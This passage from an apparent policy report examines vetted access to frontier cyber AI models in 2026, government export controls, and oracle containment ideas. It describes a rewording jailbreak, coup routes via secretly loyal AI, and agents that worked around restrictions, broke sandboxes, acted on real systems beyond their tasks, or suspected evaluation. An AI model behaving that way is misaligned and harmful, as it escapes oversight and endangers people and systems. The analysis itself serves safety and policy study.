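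These averages count every day of unauthorised use as equally harmful, which is wrong for a model that can write an exploit overnight. Even after closing an account, the company needs the stored prompts to find out what the thief asked for and warn the owners of the affected software.

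## Who chooses the operators

Anthropic and OpenAI write the entry rules for their restricted models, judge the applications and decide whom to expel. In June 2026 the US government took over some of these decisions. It barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and OpenAI then released a new model only to customers the administration had approved. A company and a government were now disputing who should control AI products already on sale, a question Bostrom had raised about powerful AI in 2005.

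### Eighteen days of restrictions

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave government agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials.

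The order's wording puts the government ahead of the first vetted customers, though news reports described this as a review before public release. The same part of the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. On 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his researchers had jailbroken Fable. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) adds that Jassy was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

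On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. US export law treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

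Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it suspended all customers' access to both models that evening. The usual identity checks would not have helped much, because most users had never shown a document and an American driver's licence does not prove citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

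Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the administration's request, limited it to about 20 customers the administration had approved. Hours later Anthropic said it could restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of American organisations. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had far stronger safeguards. That order of release makes some sense for a rule about foreigners, because a company can check a short list of American organisations but not the users of a public chatbot.

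The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon research at Anthropic's request. Kahn (2026) gives her account in *‘Fix this code’*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review code with known flaws for security problems, and it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it wrote patches. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

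This sounds milder than Anthropic's description, in which the model once wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) also reports that Amazon's concern centred on "proofs of concept", meaning code that proves a flaw is real. The accounts are probably compatible, because a good test script for a patch can also demonstrate the attack. Testers often trigger the flaw in the old version, then check that the new version stops it.

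The research did show that a small change of wording got past a safeguard. An attacker could use the same trick, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. But the flaws were already known, and according to Moussouris, the trick did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos alarming, which was to find several new flaws and chain them into a complete attack without help.

Moussouris thought nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She was half right, since Anthropic's new classifier stops the technique but also interrupts ordinary debugging more often.

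### The government's reasons

Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, so could foreign adversaries. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official also complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Officials claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking said it had at first dismissed the Amazon report as "not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter.

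The complaint about the executive order is weak, since the framework was voluntary and agencies still had seven weeks to write it. It is also unclear what the government had agreed to. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says only that Anthropic notified officials several times and they did not object.

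The government had a better case on the customer list for Mythos. Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Other reports named the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

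An AI company can check a firm's registration and its security staff, but it has no intelligence service to find out who really influences the firm. A government may know, so it has a good claim to be consulted. The same case suggests that consultation can work without a ban. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company cut off the telecommunications firm soon after officials asked.

Politics may have mattered too. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using the models and labelling the company a "supply chain risk". A White House official told Axios that this dispute was completely unrelated, but Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders could not check that claim. One source close to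 the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be an "attitude fix" by Anthropic, which is not a security criterion.

### The critics

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook now at the security company Corridor, organised an open letter against the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) summarises their main argument, that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's older models or from the Chinese model Kimi, none of which the order covered.

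If that is right, restricting Fable alone protected almost nobody. Anthropic's later tests support the claim, but only for the Amazon technique. The signatories went further and wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. That is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. The investor David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington in April with what amounted to news of a "cyber weapon". If a company describes its model that way, it should expect officials to ask who has access to it.

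Stamos later told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He was probably exaggerating, since at least five companies besides Amazon had called officials before the shutdown.

OpenAI cooperated but said that this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default". One reason to object was that OpenAI had judged Sol to be better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and to fall short of the company's risk threshold. Another was that OpenAI had designed its vetting scheme for thousands of defenders, and nearly all of them had to wait while about 20 customers, whom it did not name, got the new model. OpenAI did accept a phased release because it remained unclear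 what Sol could do when combined with other tools.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, accused the administration of deciding company by company who gets a model, with "No law. No process. No oversight," according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report. Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, thought export restrictions on AI might sometimes be justified but wanted Congress to write a framework for testing and approving models.

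Many of the critics would accept some government power over releases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Defense One (2026) reports that the open letter's signatories wanted democratic rule-making and enough time for a company to fix a problem before enforcement. Ninety minutes was not enough, since Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks on the fix they eventually agreed on.

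### The rules that apply now

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are gone, and the executive order's framework is voluntary. Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported later in the year that it was still secret.

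Secrecy is reasonable for the tests, since a published hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on it. It is much harder to justify for the rules on choosing trusted partners. An organisation that officials leave off a list cannot correct a mistake if it doesn't know the selection criteria. It also has no remedy under the order, which expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government.

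Anthropic has also promised to give selected government partners early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards. It has promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and to provide staff and computing power for government tests. The government already helps review applications for the top tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme.

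Nothing in the voluntary framework stops the Commerce Department from trying export controls again. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that Lutnick's letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The letter relied on powers that Congress did not design for publicly available AI systems, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so Bullock's objection was not tested in court. A company that loses its best product overnight has a strong incentive to settle before a judge rules.

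### Two companies as gatekeepers

Even without government involvement, Anthropic and OpenAI have a lot of power over who gets to defend themselves with the best models. In June, Axios described their access schemes as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure. Now even a firm with excellent staff may lose customers to a rival if only the rival has access to the best models.

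The two companies also have a financial stake in whom they admit, because they earn revenue from those defenders and both sell security tools that compete with some applicants' products. These interests can become complicated. Amazon, for example, was among the first members of Project Glasswing, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers then wrote the report that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best models from the market. Nobody has shown that either AI company rejected an applicant for commercial reasons, but an applicant who suspected it would have little hope of proving it.

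Both companies have answered part of the charge by opening broader lower tiers. Anthropic also now publishes its criteria, which makes favouritism harder to hide because a rejected firm can check itself against them. The company still judges every application. An independent regulator could judge them instead, as European regulators do for researchers who want data from large online platforms, but it would need technical staff and quick decisions to be useful during an attack.

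Another answer is to help people who never get access. Both companies have subsidised defenders, and other technology companies fund similar work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described new funding for tools that help maintainers confirm real flaws and filter out poor reports. The money goes through Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security. Everyone who installs the patched software benefits, including people who aren't approved users. But donors decide which projects to support, and the funding doesn't help protect software that only one hospital or factory uses.

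### Allies, small firms and poorer countries

All of Glasswing's launch partners were American, and foreign governments and businesses quickly asked to join. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had joined by June. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that on 1 June, the day before the executive order, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos.

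Eleven days later, the export controls shut every European out of Mythos 5. The order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so foreign partners should have kept access to the older Mythos Preview. But when Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, only American organisations got it, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners. An ally's power company could have met every requirement and still lost access because of a dispute in Washington.

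At the G7 summit on 17 June, Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation, but his own company's experience gave them a reason to splinter. A government that cannot rely on an American model has to build its own or turn to open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off and many of which are Chinese.

Small organisations in the United States have received more political attention. In May members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked the National Cyber Director to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. The executive order then directed agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Access may not help a rural hospital much if nobody on its staff can assess a list of flaws or install the fixes.

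Poorer countries are in a worse position. Most of the members Anthropic added in June were organisations where an attack could affect more than 100 million people, and few countries have that many. The national bank of a small country could therefore be vital to everyone there and still rank far below a large American software company.

The application route that opened in October is fairer to such a bank, because the lowest tier does not require global importance. The higher tiers still favour places where firms can afford certified testers and where a public registry lists critical infrastructure. Patches to widely used software reach every country, but they don't fix a locally written tax or payment system. Open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, so a country that waits half a year for access may get it after attackers have a similar model.

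### The developers' own staff

The employees who build a new model can use it for weeks or months before outsiders do, without applying through any of these schemes. They sometimes use it without the safeguards that apply to customers, and their employer decides what they may ask. While it was in force, the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not their American colleagues, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

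The executive order hardly touches companies' internal use of their own models. Developers may ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the 30 days of government access are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, so they would never begin for a company that kept a powerful model to itself. Outsiders have learned something about internal use from METR, which has studied it at four companies, but only on terms the companies accepted.

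Internal use has already gone wrong by accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and Anthropic found that, in rare cases, its own models got around safety classifiers. Early writers on oracle AI also worried about deliberate misuse by a team that wanted power for itself. A chief executive might be able to order the developer's monitoring switched off, while a dishonest customer has to hide from it.

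### How a small group might seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the modern form of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They note that seizing a country has always required many people's help. A general needs soldiers who will obey, and a president who ignores an election result needs officials and police to comply. Their ability to refuse is an important protection, even in established democracies. AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work could remove this protection by doing the jobs of everyone who might refuse.

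They describe three routes to such a coup:

- A political or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The head of an AI project builds systems with a secret loyalty. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
- A few senior people in a company or government have sole use of AI that far outperforms everyone else at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. They use it to gain influence until they can take over.

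The last route depends directly on who has access. If only a few people can use an unreleased model, they can use many copies of it to pursue a political plan while everyone who might resist has weaker tools or doesn't know the model exists. The gap could widen quickly if AI does most AI research, because the group with the best model would also improve it fastest.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several other parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

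Sharing is the most awkward of these proposals, because every added group makes a leak more likely. Vetted access is a compromise that lets several institutions use a model without releasing it to the public. Current schemes admit people for security work or biology. They would protect better against a coup if they also admitted people whose job is to monitor those in power, such as a legislature's technical staff, and let them use the model for that purpose.

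One objection is that AI is still a long way from replacing an army or a civil service. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about future systems, so the weakness of current ones does not refute their argument, but it does affect how urgent the danger is. In August, Anthropic's central estimate was that AI had a little less than doubled the speed of its research. That is a large effect for a business, but far from the runaway lead the argument depends on.

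Competition is a second reason for doubt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have models of broadly similar strength, and each would probably notice if a rival used its model to interfere in politics. A lead of a few months might not be long enough to take over a country. Such a lead would be more dangerous if research sped up so much that a few months could bring what used to be years of progress. The protection from competition also disappears if the companies merge their projects or a government puts them under one command.

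A company also has no soldiers. It could steal secrets, manipulate voters or blackmail officials, but a government could still send police to its offices and cut the power to its data centres. The secret-loyalty route is more plausible for a company than an open bid for power because it would let the company use the army's weapons. This also suggests that a head of state who already commands armed forces may be the greater danger.

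That complicates any plan to control the companies through the government. Closer oversight makes it harder for a chief executive to misuse a model in secret, but it may also let a president influence who else gets access. An administration that approves customers individually could reserve a model for agencies it trusts and refuse it to a state government that criticizes it or a city run by the opposition. There is no evidence that this happened in June, and the executive order tells agencies to help state and local authorities. But the rules for choosing partners are still secret, so those authorities would find it hard to tell whether officials had left them out for security or political reasons.

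## What vetting people cannot fix

Vetting mainly addresses one of the five worries in *Thinking inside the box*, that operators would misuse the machine on purpose. The others depend at least partly on the machine, its answers or its competitors. Even if every approved user were honest, skilled and exactly who they claimed to be, the model could mislead them or damage a system they never meant to touch. A true answer could still be too dangerous to share, and a rival could publish an equally capable model for anyone to download.

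### From short answers to autonomous agents

The 2012 rules called for narrow questions and short answers, but an approved security tester in 2026 gives an agent a broad goal, such as breaking into a client's network. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task and chooses most of the steps itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated attack that AISI uses to test such agents. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

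Having a committee vote on every step an agent takes would remove most of the agent's benefit. Access schemes also lift more of an agent's restrictions when its user is more trusted. That makes sense as a defence against malicious users. But the rule about narrow questions was a defence against the machine's own choices, and an agent makes as many of those for an honest customer as for a criminal.

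### How persuasive the models are

In the AI-box games, a human played the AI. There is now much better evidence about how well real models persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat instead.

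The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI models shifted those ratings 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results.

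In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and Claude by about 21p.

One result supports the old rule about short answers. The AI usually replied with about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. But the limits only brought the AI down to the level of an excellent debater, who can still change minds. The researchers imposed both limits together, so the experiment can't show whether length or speed matters more.

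None of this shows that an AI could talk a security engineer into releasing it. The participants were paid volunteers with little reason to resist, and the researchers had told the AI what to argue for. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later. This fading matters less if the AI needs to persuade the operator only once, since someone who approves a dangerous step can't always undo it after changing their mind.

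The findings about accuracy are more worrying for approved users. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An engineer reading an agent's long explanation of why an action is safe has a similar problem, though engineers can test many technical claims. Knowledge of the subject helped only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. That comparison doesn't measure experts' overall resistance to persuasion, but it gives no reason to think a certificate in penetration testing would protect someone.

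Application checks look for false identities and, as far as they can, bad intentions. An honest person who is easy to persuade passes both.

### Accidents under trusted operators

Recent accidents at AI companies and a government institute more closely resemble what could happen with a vetted customer. The people in charge were professionals with permission to run the models, and the agents still did things nobody had asked for.

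Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

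The UK institute had a similar accident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people and systems beyond the task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added monitoring during the tests and reconsidered how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

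Few operators could be better qualified than a government body whose job is to test dangerous models. Stricter vetting would not have prevented either accident, because the right people were already in charge. The cases are weak evidence of how often approved customers have accidents, since testers deliberately put models in difficult situations. Customers might have fewer accidents because they don't do this, or they might just notice fewer. Even developers can be slow to respond. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

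Better training can reduce such accidents much more than better vetting can. Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) with deliberate gaps that a model could get through. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This improvement makes every approved customer's agent safer without changing who is approved.

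At a breach rate of 3.1% per scenario, someone who ran 20 such scenarios would still have about a 47% chance of at least one breach, if they were independent. Ordinary customers should see a much lower rate per task because they don't usually leave gaps on purpose, but a busy red team may run thousands of tasks.

A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of cases. The tests therefore include very few cases in which the model didn't consider this, and provide little evidence of how it behaves in such cases. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it behaved better because it considered the possibility.

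An authorised attack on a client's network looks a lot like an evaluation, so a model may wrongly conclude that its targets are simulated and take risks it would avoid on a live system. Something like this may have contributed to the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, where the instructions described a simulation but the targets were real.

Customers can monitor their agents, often by having a second AI model read an agent's actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this is getting more difficult. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. An honest customer who leaves an agent running overnight depends more on those properties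 than on anything in their application for access.

### Two designs for a safer oracle

Some oracle researchers tried to prevent manipulation by changing the machine instead of choosing its operators. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers a deliberately pessimistic case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward from escaping, and has at least one answer available that would lead people to release it. The paper proposes two designs that should be safe even then.

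The first, the counterfactual oracle, can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people read its answer only after that. The oracle therefore can't get a reward by manipulating its readers.

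The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the true value of whatever the question asks about, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means an honest best estimate gets the highest average score. One such rule is 2*oF* − *o*². If the true value is 6, an answer of 6 scores 36, while 5 and 7 both score 35.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Once a prediction is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been if nobody had seen the prediction, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

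The prediction is off by 1.8, but it is correct about what would have happened if nobody had seen it. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy could get a perfect score by predicting 10.5, because publishing that figure would influence the market and bring the profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to do this.

This design works only for questions that an automatic system can score without anyone reading the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, for example, people must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

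The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. Suppose the list contains five companies, and the question is whose shares will perform best over the next week. The reward is (5 − *r*)/4, where *r* is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week, so the best company earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The oracle might get more reward from escaping, but the name of a company is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release it.

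The answer can still affect the result, because investors may buy the shares that the oracle names. The oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, or the oracle could give a series of answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. Combining several oracles creates the same risk. If operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, two oracles could together choose among 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked for safety.

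Vetting users doesn't change a model's incentives or how much it can write. Products such as Claude Security return results in a fixed form, a little like low-bandwidth oracles, but a suggested repair to a program can easily contain thousands of bits. A true low-bandwidth oracle could not write the repair, though it might choose which of 30 reported flaws a company should fix first, which takes fewer than five bits.

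These limits make both designs a poor fit for the agents that customers now pay for. The designs also assume a machine that maximises exactly the reward its developers specified, and it isn't clear that current models do this. Neither design makes a dangerous answer safe, since a counterfactual oracle could give an honest description of how to break a widely used cipher.

### When the answer itself is dangerous

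Anthropic and OpenAI faced a problem of this kind in 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the affected algorithms, not just repair one faulty program.

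The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's notice, which linked the advice to discoveries that AI companies had reported. The same day, eight large technology companies backed faster migration in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

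At least one outside company already knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and advised people to assume that it affected RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, two widely used methods. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own explanation three days after the NSA's notice, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the findings only weaken them or break them completely.

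Announcing a flaw without describing it led, according to Johnson, to a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from becoming vulnerable. British officials and the two companies said there was no immediate threat, but outsiders had no way to check this.

The announcement may also have helped attackers a little. Someone searching for such a weakness now knows that one exists and that AI can help find it, which makes a long search more worthwhile. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. If Prince's advice was accurate, it also narrowed the search.

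Saying nothing would probably have been worse. Replacing encryption throughout an organisation is slow and expensive, and few organisations would hurry without a reason. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Switching to new algorithms later cannot protect messages they have already copied, so every month of delay exposes more of them. Revealing that the weaknesses exist while keeping the methods secret was a reasonable compromise, though a clearer first announcement might have prevented some of the panic.

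Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing the details helped other researchers without giving criminals anything to exploit immediately.

Vetting applicants would have made no difference to the December findings, because the developers' own researchers were the first to get the dangerous answer. It also would not be a good way to decide who sees the answer next, since most approved defenders don't need the method to follow the advice to change algorithms.

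The companies therefore restricted the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are also adding protections to both the models they sell and the ones they use internally, so that none will help anyone devise new ways to break common encryption. SecureBio takes a similar approach to the most dangerous biology questions, which almost nobody can get answered, whatever their credentials. The 2012 rule that operators should publish their questions in advance would have worked badly here. If an operator had published a question about a particular cipher and then gone silent, attackers would have known to look for weaknesses in that cipher.

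Even the replacement algorithms may not last. Johnson reports that separate research by Anthropic found theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though not serious enough to stop organisations from using them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) adds that researchers expect attacks to improve, and treats the ability to switch algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness.

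### How long rivals take to catch up

The joint statement also gave a reason not to restrict such research in the United States: "American labs are not the only research labs." Writers on oracle AI feared that this kind of reasoning would push a careful team to drop its precautions. Vetted access avoids part of the problem because checking customers hardly slows the developer's own researchers. But it can't stop a rival from releasing a similar model without any checks.

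Open-weight releases do the most to undermine a restriction. Two government bodies have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. One of them, AISI, estimates a lag of four to seven months, based mainly on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks on computer networks.

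The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for hacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It also compared general ability, and Raschka did the same for newer models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
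| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 64 days |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 175 days |

The 64-day gap is a poor guide to hacking ability, partly because Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. It was also unusually short, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap in general ability of about four months, from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the best existing models.

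Open models may also lag further behind restricted ones than the table suggests. When CAISI tested how well models could write exploits for flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web code, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

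Moonshot's Kimi K3, the next leading open model, was released in July and narrowed the gap but did not close it. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it jointly and found it significantly less capable at hacking than the newest leading models. On a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The two agencies still judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access.

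*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did the same later that year. Irregular found that the best closed models were still clearly better at keeping a long attack going after setbacks.

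No comparable measurement appears to exist for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, but its test measured willingness and detail and did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other fields. A company that restricts a biology model therefore has little idea how long the restriction will matter. That uncertainty is a poor reason to drop the restriction, since releasing the model too early could do much more harm than restricting it for too long.

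### What a few months are worth

The hacking figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a restriction gives defenders, which is the lag minus their wait for access. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would have ended between early August and early November. Organisations admitted at launch would have had the full four to seven months. Those that joined at the beginning of June would have had about two to five months. A defender who had to wait until applications opened on 6 October would have had a month at most.

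The estimate depends on open models catching up with Mythos Preview at the usual rate, and they may not. Newer versions of Mythos also restart the catch-up period, but only for abilities the older version lacked. Even so, a slow application process can use up much of the time a restriction is meant to provide.

The best reply to scepticism about restrictions is that even a short lead lets defenders fix flaws permanently. AISI describes the lag as preparation time. A flaw that defenders repair in those months is gone when attackers get a similar model, so the benefit can far outlast the restriction. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argued in an August letter that organisations had only months to prepare. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

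This reply is strong for a company that can repair its own software quickly, but much weaker for people who depend on others to repair theirs. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day of a four-month lead and the maintainer takes the customary 90 days to release a patch. Users then have about 30 days to install it before attackers have a comparable open model. With a seven-month lead, they have about 120 days. If the lead is 64 days, attackers could start looking for the flaw almost four weeks before the patch comes out.

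Those calculations assume that the maintainer will repair the flaw. Defenders already find flaws much faster than maintainers repair them, so adding people to write and install patches may help more than giving defenders a longer lead.

A few months help less in biology, because there is no patch to install. Scientists could use the time to improve DNA screening or disease surveillance, which would help against many pathogens. A vaccine is harder to prepare in advance, because they would have to guess which pathogen it should target.

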